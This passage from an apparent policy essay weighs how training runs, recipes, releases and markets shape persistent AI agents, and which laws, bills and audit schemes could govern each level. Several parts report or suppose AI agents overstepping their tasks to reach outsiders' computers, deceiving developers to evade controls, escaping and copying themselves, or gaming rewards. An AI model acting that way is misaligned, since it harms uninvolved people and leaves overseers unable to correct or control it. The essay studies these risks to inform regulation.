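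Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) disputes the assumption that all these pressures lead to agents with far-reaching goals. Drexler describes AI development as a process that produces services. Each service performs a particular task, such as translation, and developers work to make it better at that task. In this view, agents are one class of product among many, and progress doesn't depend on them.

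In this view, strong optimization can make a system safer. If developers tune a translation system very hard, it has little room for behavior that doesn't help it translate. Companies can combine specialized services to do broad work, including developing new services. Drexler also argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, because a fast system can offer plans and let people choose among them. He lists addictive products and misuse by bad actors among the risks of AI services.

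The newsletter *Import AI* (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of services. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that development has continued in this direction and that systems made of many components have become dominant. He describes "agentic" workflows as ways of organizing work on tasks. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, treats his refusal to think of AI in human terms as central to his outlook.

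Drexler's position conflicts less with the rise of coding agents than it might seem to. An agent that accepts a request, works for two hours and stops provides a bounded service. In that time it may try many approaches and overcome many obstacles, which makes its behavior strongly goal-achieving. But his claim is about whether the agent's goals extend beyond the task, and a long task doesn't require them to.

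But limiting an agent's task doesn't guarantee limits on the means it uses. In the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, agents with narrow assignments reached outsiders' computers. Some customers would also pay for a much less bounded agent, such as one that makes as much money as it can with hardly any supervision. Bounded services may cover most useful work and still leave a profitable market for less bounded agents. Drexler's argument is strongest where developers can specify the task well and a person wants to make the important choices anyway.

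### Removing one level at a time

One way to judge which level makes the biggest difference is to imagine repeating Composer's history without one of them. The result depends on what replaces the missing level. Without recipe selection, for example, researchers might pick recipes at random or never change the recipe. The table replaces the missing level with random or fixed choices.

| Level removed | What replaces it | Likely effect on the next model | Likely effect after several years |
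|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Cursor ships Kimi K2.5 as it received it | Loses everything Composer learned from Cursor's tasks | Progress depends entirely on suppliers |
| Recipe | Cursor adopts proposed changes at random | Still works, but with more faults like the loss of edits | Falls far behind |
| Release | Cursor always ships the final checkpoint | Usually about the same | More bad releases, which customers have to filter out |
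| Market | Cursor gets a fixed budget whatever customers do | No change | Depends on what the managers want to build |

These are guesses, though Cursor's history supports the ones about recipes and releases. Without a release standard, for example, the company might have shipped one of its weak early prototypes. That history doesn't show what Cursor would have built on a guaranteed budget.

The first row removes only Cursor's own training. If Moonshot's training were removed too, the weights would be random and the model couldn't write a sentence. Training is therefore necessary, but so is a reward function or some other standard to train toward. Removing either one destroys most of the result, so the two losses add up to more than the whole result.

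Suppose a model finishes 10 percent of long tasks. Better rewards alone would raise this to 15 percent and longer training alone to 12 percent, but the two together raise it to 60 percent. Removing the better rewards then lowers the rate by 48 points, and removing the longer training instead lowers it by 45. These losses sum to 93 points, although the whole gain was only 50. One fair way to divide the gain is the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Better rewards contribute 5 points if added first and 48 if added second, for an average of 26.5. Longer training gets 23.5. These shares add up to the full gain, but a company can't use them to predict what would happen if it changed only one factor.

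In practice, the training recipe seems to have the most influence within a single generation of models. Researchers can change what training rewards within days, and every later update reflects the change. Choosing a different checkpoint usually makes less difference, because all the candidates come from similar recipes. At the release level, settings such as permissions are the exception.

Over several years, customer demand probably does more to produce goal-achieving behavior than any one training recipe. If customers refused to pay for agents that work unsupervised, companies would have less money and less reason to train them, and researchers would write different rewards. This is an effect of total demand, and one firm's success or failure may change very little if others are ready to sell the same product.

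### What data would settle the split

With the right records, someone could measure much of this. Suppose that last year's products, weighted by use, finished an average of 40 percent of long tasks without help. This year, researchers measure the same trait at each stage across several firms:

| Stage | Average share finished | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's products, weighted by use | 40% | |
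| Models from all the recipes that firms tried | 44% | +4 |
| Candidates from the recipes they kept | 52% | +8 |
| Models they released | 53% | +1 |
| Released models, weighted by use | 55% | +2 |

In this invented industry, the choice of recipes contributes 8 of the 15 points, the choice of releases contributes 1, and buyers' choices contribute 2. The remaining 4 points include everything that made this year's trials better on average, such as stronger base models, more computing power and new ideas.

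To fill in such a table, firms would have to test the models they rejected as well as the ones they released. Rejected models rarely become public, and without them nobody can compare the selected models with all those that were available. Every model would need the same tasks, permissions and time limits, so that differences in settings weren't mistaken for differences in weights.

Researchers would then need records of which weights, recipes and training data each model inherited, including anything a firm copied from a rival. They would also need usage figures that separate agents from chat. The records would have to include firms that entered or closed during the period, which Dosi and colleagues could not identify in their data.

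A firm could separate the effect of the recipe from that of the individual training run by training several small models with the same recipe but different random starting points. If these models differed as much as models from different recipes, chance events during training would explain much of the variation. If they were nearly identical, the recipe would explain most of it. Few companies could afford to run this test with full-size models.

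Even complete records would leave the causes uncertain, since at any of these stages persistence could have been favored only because it accompanies another trait that was selected. Firms could learn more by choosing at random between two nearly equal candidates, or by offering some customers the same model with different limits on how long it works.

An influence that all firms share is the hardest to measure, because comparing firms can't reveal it. If every company expects customers to want more autonomy, the average of all the recipes they try will rise, and the effect will be counted in the table's first 4 points. To measure it, researchers would have to compare markets where customers want different things. For example, they could compare agents for hospitals, where a person may have to approve each step, with agents for software companies that pay for finished work.

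## Which levels can be governed, and by whom?

Customer demand may do more than any single training recipe to produce persistent agents, but no one can dictate what customers want. A government that wants to influence AI systems therefore has to find a level where a rule would work. It can help to ask who can act at that level, what an outsider can observe, how soon an error would show, and whether pressure from another level would undo the rule.

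| Level | Who can act | What an outsider can observe | How soon an error shows | What could undo a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | The firm's engineers | Almost nothing without access to the logs | Hours to days, if someone is watching | The model finds another way to score |
| Recipe | Researchers and managers | Documents, and whatever inspectors see | Weeks to months | Rivals with more capable models |
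| Release | Product teams and regulators | Test results, then the product itself | Days for common faults, much longer for rare ones | Use inside the company, copies of open weights |
| Market | Buyers, investors, courts, lawmakers | Prices, sales and public incidents | Months to years | Sellers and buyers in other countries |

Speed makes the lower levels hard to govern. One bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would give its regulator 180 days to write the first rules. At its fastest rate, Cursor could produce more than 800 checkpoints of Composer in that time. A regulator can't supervise individual updates, but it can require a firm to have people who supervise them, and it can check that they are doing so.

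### Two laws and three bills

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places special duties on makers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The duties took effect in August 2025. The Act's timetable let the European Commission start fining these makers a year later, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

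California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

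| Law or bill | Training run and recipe | Release | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | Records of training methods and design choices | Testing and incident reports for the most capable models; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Information for firms that build on the model |
| SB 53 (law) | A safety framework that also covers internal use | A public report with each new model; incident reports to the state | Published frameworks that buyers can compare |
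| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | Auditors with access to internal records; emergency orders can halt development | A public report with each new model; emergency orders can halt deployment | A public registry and redacted audit reports |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Indirect, through the conditions for approval | Government approval before release | Keeps unapproved models from buyers |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Power to block dangerous models | Liability for harm to third parties |

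The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing their own new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that her November revision made the Act a minimum that states can exceed. It also added a category of catastrophic risk for AI that trains its own more powerful successors.

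The other two proposals are only weeks old. Targeted News Service reports that Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a draft text soon after.

### Limits on rewards and practice environments

A law could forbid particular rewards. For example, it might ban developers from rewarding a model for passing the government's safety test, so that the test stays useful as an independent measure of safety. An inspector could check compliance by reading the reward code, but a firm could comply and still train the model on a nearly identical test.

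A list of forbidden rewards would also have missed Composer's drift toward asking questions, since nothing in that reward function looked wrong at first. A rule about procedure would have worked better. Regulators could require developers to track certain behaviors during training, set limits in advance, and stop the run when a behavior crosses its limit. Cursor's engineers did roughly this, though no law required it.

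Practice environments are easier to regulate. An inspector can check for the kind of configuration error behind Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment. The check takes little effort and gives a clear result before the run begins, and passing it doesn't make a model less competitive.

Lawmakers have mostly not regulated rewards. The closest thing to a limit on training is in the SAFE AI Act, a bill that would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Hashim and colleagues. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the length of tasks that agents can handle kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time.

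### Documents and inspectors

The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document how they trained them, including the main design choices and what the model is "designed to optimise for". They must give this documentation to regulators on request. Makers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

Such records let a regulator compare training recipes after something goes wrong. They are less useful for preventing failures, since an accurate description of a reward function doesn't show what a model learned from it.

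Incident reporting rules address the model's behavior more directly. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, left this kind of deception out of its definition. The FRONTIER Act's July text includes it. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude deception in tests designed to provoke it, so a company need not report what is probably its earliest evidence of the problem.

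An inspector inside the company can see more. Senator Schiff calls truly independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions and argues that the law should require every company to have them (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). California officials proposed independent lab monitors in November. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

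The FRONTIER Act's July text would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor with a government license. The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The auditor could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

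That would differ considerably from METR's reviews of Anthropic, which the company could redact or veto. But the developer would still choose and presumably pay its auditor, much as companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them. An auditor that refers a client's model to the government risks losing the client. The bill addresses this with licensing and an annual federal report on the auditors' independence. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would avoid this conflict of interest, although they might later want jobs at the companies they evaluate.

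### Approving a release or stopping it afterwards

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can release a model unless the Secretary of Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

An overworked agency would cause different problems under the two bills. If it has to approve every model, it will delay safe ones or approve every model without careful review. If it has to find the dangerous models, it will miss some.

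The number of staff needed to examine new models can be roughly estimated. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) counts about five frontier labs. If each releases a model every two months, the agency has 30 to examine per year. If each examination takes one team six weeks, the work adds up to 180 weeks, which requires nearly four full-time teams. With two teams, almost half of the models would still be unexamined at the end of the year. The institute likewise argues that a mandatory evaluation is only as binding as the agency's capacity to carry it out. With so few labs, it argues, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

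Even with enough staff, tests before release will miss rare behavior, so regulators also need a way to act later. The FRONTIER Act's July text would let the Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Internal use matters because a developer's employees may work with a dangerous model before its public release.

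An order to stop is useful only if the developer can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). This would work for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, but if the developer has published the weights, other people's copies would keep running. Publishing weights is therefore the one release decision that no later order can reverse, which is a good reason to examine it more strictly than the others.

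### Changing what the market rewards

Liability can give a firm a financial reason to avoid harming people who aren't its customers. Suppose a more persistent agent earns a company an extra $2 million a year, but breaks into an outsider's system once every two years and does $10 million of damage. The average damage is $5 million a year. Without liability, the company profits from the agent's persistence. If the victims recover all their losses, the company loses $3 million a year and has a reason to remove the trait. But if only one victim in four recovers its losses and the rest recover nothing, the company's expected liability falls to $1.25 million a year and the trait is profitable again.

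The effect of liability depends on whether victims can find out what happened and prove it. Logs of an agent's actions would help them, so documentation duties and liability reinforce each other. Liability is weaker against catastrophes, since a company can't pay more than it owns.

Liability is also slow. A lawsuit that takes three years will concern a model the company replaced several generations ago. The suit can still affect current training recipes if managers expect similar suits over current models. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a separate Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms, though the draft as it stood in September would also have overridden state AI laws. The Institute for Security and Technology says liability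 gives other obligations consequences, and criticizes the blueprint it reviewed for stating the idea as a single principle without a workable standard.

Governments can also act as buyers. A health service could refuse to buy any agent that proceeds without a doctor's approval, or require vendors to report how often their agents cheat. This needs no authority over how anyone trains a model, and even the July version of the FRONTIER Act left states free to set their own purchasing rules. But purchasing rules only influence companies that want the contract. A vendor could also sell the government a cautious configuration of the same weights it sells elsewhere, so procurement may affect how models are configured more than how they are trained.

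Disclosure helps buyers who already care about a trait, and common standards make it harder for careless firms to undercut careful ones. The usual approach combines the two by requiring firms to write and publish safety frameworks. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus on this approach is emerging among regulators that otherwise disagree.

Letting each firm write its own framework gives it a reason to promise less, since it then has fewer promises to break. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but lets them decide most of the content. The FRONTIER Act's July text would have the regulator set minimum requirements, which would limit how little a firm can promise. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs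 saying that companies currently write their own rules, and that her bill exists so that safety doesn't depend on a company's promise.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outran its safety procedures.

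Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. It begins instead with recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans a safety roadmap and published risk reports, with provisions for outside review. An appendix deals with commitments that depend on competitors. TIME reported that the company still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

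In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

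Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything. The criticism grew in November. On the 18th, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, and included computer scientist Judea Pearl and psychologist Steven Pinker. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

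The statement had no obvious effect on investors. Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic sold shares to the public that same week at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible because a pause now puts a firm further behind its rivals. At the four-month doubling rate, rivals' agents can handle tasks 2.8 times as long after a six-month pause as when it began. At the older pace of about seven months per doubling, the factor would have been 1.8. The old policy also set no time limit on a pause.

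Still, there are reasons to doubt that competition left Anthropic no choice. The company delayed Mythos that spring, at a cost it described as very high, and went on to a record-breaking share sale, so a firm can evidently hold out for a while. Anthropic's conduct in Washington is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it was waiting for regulators. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to block a dangerous release. A discussion draft may not show what a company would finally accept, but a firm that needed rules to protect it from careless rivals should want strong ones.

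The change also lets outsiders observe more. Under the old policy, Anthropic itself judged whether its safeguards were adequate, so outsiders had no reliable way to know when a pause was due. Under the new one, it publishes risk reports, and METR's criticism of the August report gave the public evidence that a private decision not to pause would not have provided. However, the new policy does less to ensure an adequate response if outsiders observe something alarming.

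Neither version could bind the company for long, because the company can rewrite its own policy. Anthropic lists three more versions between April 2 and May 26, 2026. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and the reasons for the change within 30 days, but does not stop the developer from weakening the framework. Although one case can't establish what every firm would do, it suggests that a promise about training needs someone outside the firm to enforce it, and that the promise is more likely to last if rivals have made the same one.

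### Controlling reproduction

Some proposals draw on evolutionary theory and would remove the conditions that selection requires. Müller and colleagues want central control over the reproduction of AI systems that can evolve. They compare this to controlling diseases that jump from animals to people. They argue that scientists had identified all the conceivable routes such diseases could take before COVID-19, and that stricter regulation could have restricted those routes. Similarly, governments could restrict self-copying AI before any population of it exists.

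A rule against AI agents copying themselves does better on timing than most proposals, because it applies before there is any harm to undo. Violations would be hard to detect, though, because copying weights takes a few commands and companies do it constantly to serve customers. The rule would need to distinguish a company starting another copy of its chatbot from an agent starting another copy of itself.

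Rana and Singh offer a way to draw that line. They would assess a whole deployment, including its memory and tools, for five properties:

1. It can create new instances of itself without a person.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools, code or policies persist from one version to the next.
3. Something changes them, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging with another model.
4. Some versions do better than others, whether through rewards, benchmarks, sales or skill at evading removal.
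5. It can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud account.

The second, third and fourth properties are close to Lewontin's conditions. The first and last concern whether the process could continue without people. A company's coding agents that share and revise a common store of notes might have every property except the first. The list is useful as a warning because one new feature, such as permission to rent its own servers, could give an ordinary product the full set.

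Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep lineage records showing where each system's prompts, memories, reward models and added weights came from. Rana and Singh would allow release only if an agent could not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would also need a digital signature that the developer can revoke, an independent system would have to log risky tool use, and the agent would have to pass shutdown tests in conditions unlike its training.

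These are mostly yes-or-no rules. A number from epidemiology could supplement them: the average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. If the average is 0.5, one escaped agent leads to two copies in total, including itself. At 0.9, it leads to ten. Above 1, the population can keep growing. Investigators could estimate the average in a sealed network, although a real escape would involve defenses and computers that the test didn't include.

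Cloud companies are the natural enforcers, since an agent needs a computer to run on. They could verify that a person or registered firm is behind each account. People who own their hardware could evade the rule, as could an agent that breaks into other people's machines, so it would work best against accidental or commercial self-copying.

### Rules for a shared resource

In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) tries to change what competition favors without changing reproduction. He divides the change in an organization's performance into selection between groups, selection among the people within a group, selection among its AI agents, and terms that link people's success to the AI's performance and the AI's success to people's performance. For instance, a company could promote managers whose AI agents perform well, which would spread those managers' methods even if they contributed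 little themselves.

His equation has no separate term for differences between a system and its successor. This omission is serious in AI development, because deliberate changes to recipes probably account for much of the improvement. Like other uses of the Price equation, it also doesn't identify causes, so a regulator would have to find them by other means.

The more practical half of Harré's argument comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without exhausting them. The arrangements that lasted had clear membership, rules suited to local conditions, a say for the people who had to obey them, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offenses. Harré treats such rules as changes to the game that firms and their agents play.

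Suppose two AI firms each decide whether to keep careful safety checks. Each earns 3 if both keep them and 1 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it earns 5 and its rival earns nothing. Each firm earns more by cutting corners whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither cuts corners than if both do.

If a monitor catches half of all violations and the fine is 5, cutting corners costs a firm 2.5 on average. Careful checks then become the better choice whatever the rival does. Against a careful rival, a firm that cuts corners expects to earn 2.5, less than the 3 it would earn by being careful. Against a careless rival, it expects to lose 1.5, while a careful firm would lose nothing. If the monitor catches only one violation in five, the expected fine drops to 1 and cutting corners pays again. The fine would then have to exceed 10 to make careful checks the better choice.

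With about five frontier labs, the group is small enough for Ostrom's kind of mutual monitoring, but other conditions are missing. Farmers on an irrigation canal can see when a neighbor takes too much water, whereas AI firms keep their training methods secret. Overfishing mainly hurts others who fish there, but a runaway agent may hurt people with no connection to the industry and no say in its rules. Firms that agreed among themselves to slow down might also face an antitrust case. A public body would probably have to convene the firms and give outsiders a vote.

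### Objections

The direct cost of audits is small for the companies that would need them most. If a full-time audit cost $50 million a year, a firm that just met the FRONTIER Act's highest threshold would spend 1.5 percent of its AI development budget on it, though delay could cost far more. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry group NetChoice also objects that audits and data sharing in one bipartisan bill could expose trade secrets. That risk is real because an auditor who works for several labs would learn what each of them knows. Secrecy rules can reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

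Enforcement looks like the weaker point. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the act's July text assigns nearly every task to a new Under Secretary but does little to establish or fund the office. The Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year and allowed higher pay for technical experts. Even that annual sum is about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in a single day in the third quarter of 2026.

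The FRONTIER Act's fines are also modest compared with Anthropic's daily computing bill. The ordinary penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day would be about 1 percent of that bill, and the $10 million penalty for defying an emergency order would be about 9 percent. A company might treat the smaller fine as a cost of business, but it would find the larger one harder to ignore, partly because willfully violating an emergency order would be a crime.

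An official with the power to block any model can also use it to favor a friendly company or punish a critical one. To guard against this, the FRONTIER Act's July text makes emergency orders expire, requires the Secretary to justify them at a hearing, and allows appeals to the courts. A licensing system needs similar protections. It can also entrench the largest firms, which can best afford to apply. Central control of reproduction would concentrate power the most, because whoever held it would decide which AI systems could exist.

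Competition between governments limits all of these measures. A country with strict rules may lose business to one with looser rules, as in Critch's scenario. The same can happen between U.S. states. Federal minimum standards would limit how far states could loosen their rules to attract business, while still letting California set stricter ones.

How far a rule reaches across borders also depends on the level it governs. American inspectors could examine how Cursor trained Composer 2, but they have no authority to inspect Moonshot's training of Kimi K2.5. They could still test Composer 2, which contains whatever it inherited from Kimi, before Cursor sold it to American customers. The AI Act similarly applies to any general-purpose model on the European market, wherever its maker is based. A country that imports much of its AI may be able to control only releases and purchases unless other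 governments agree to let its inspectors in.
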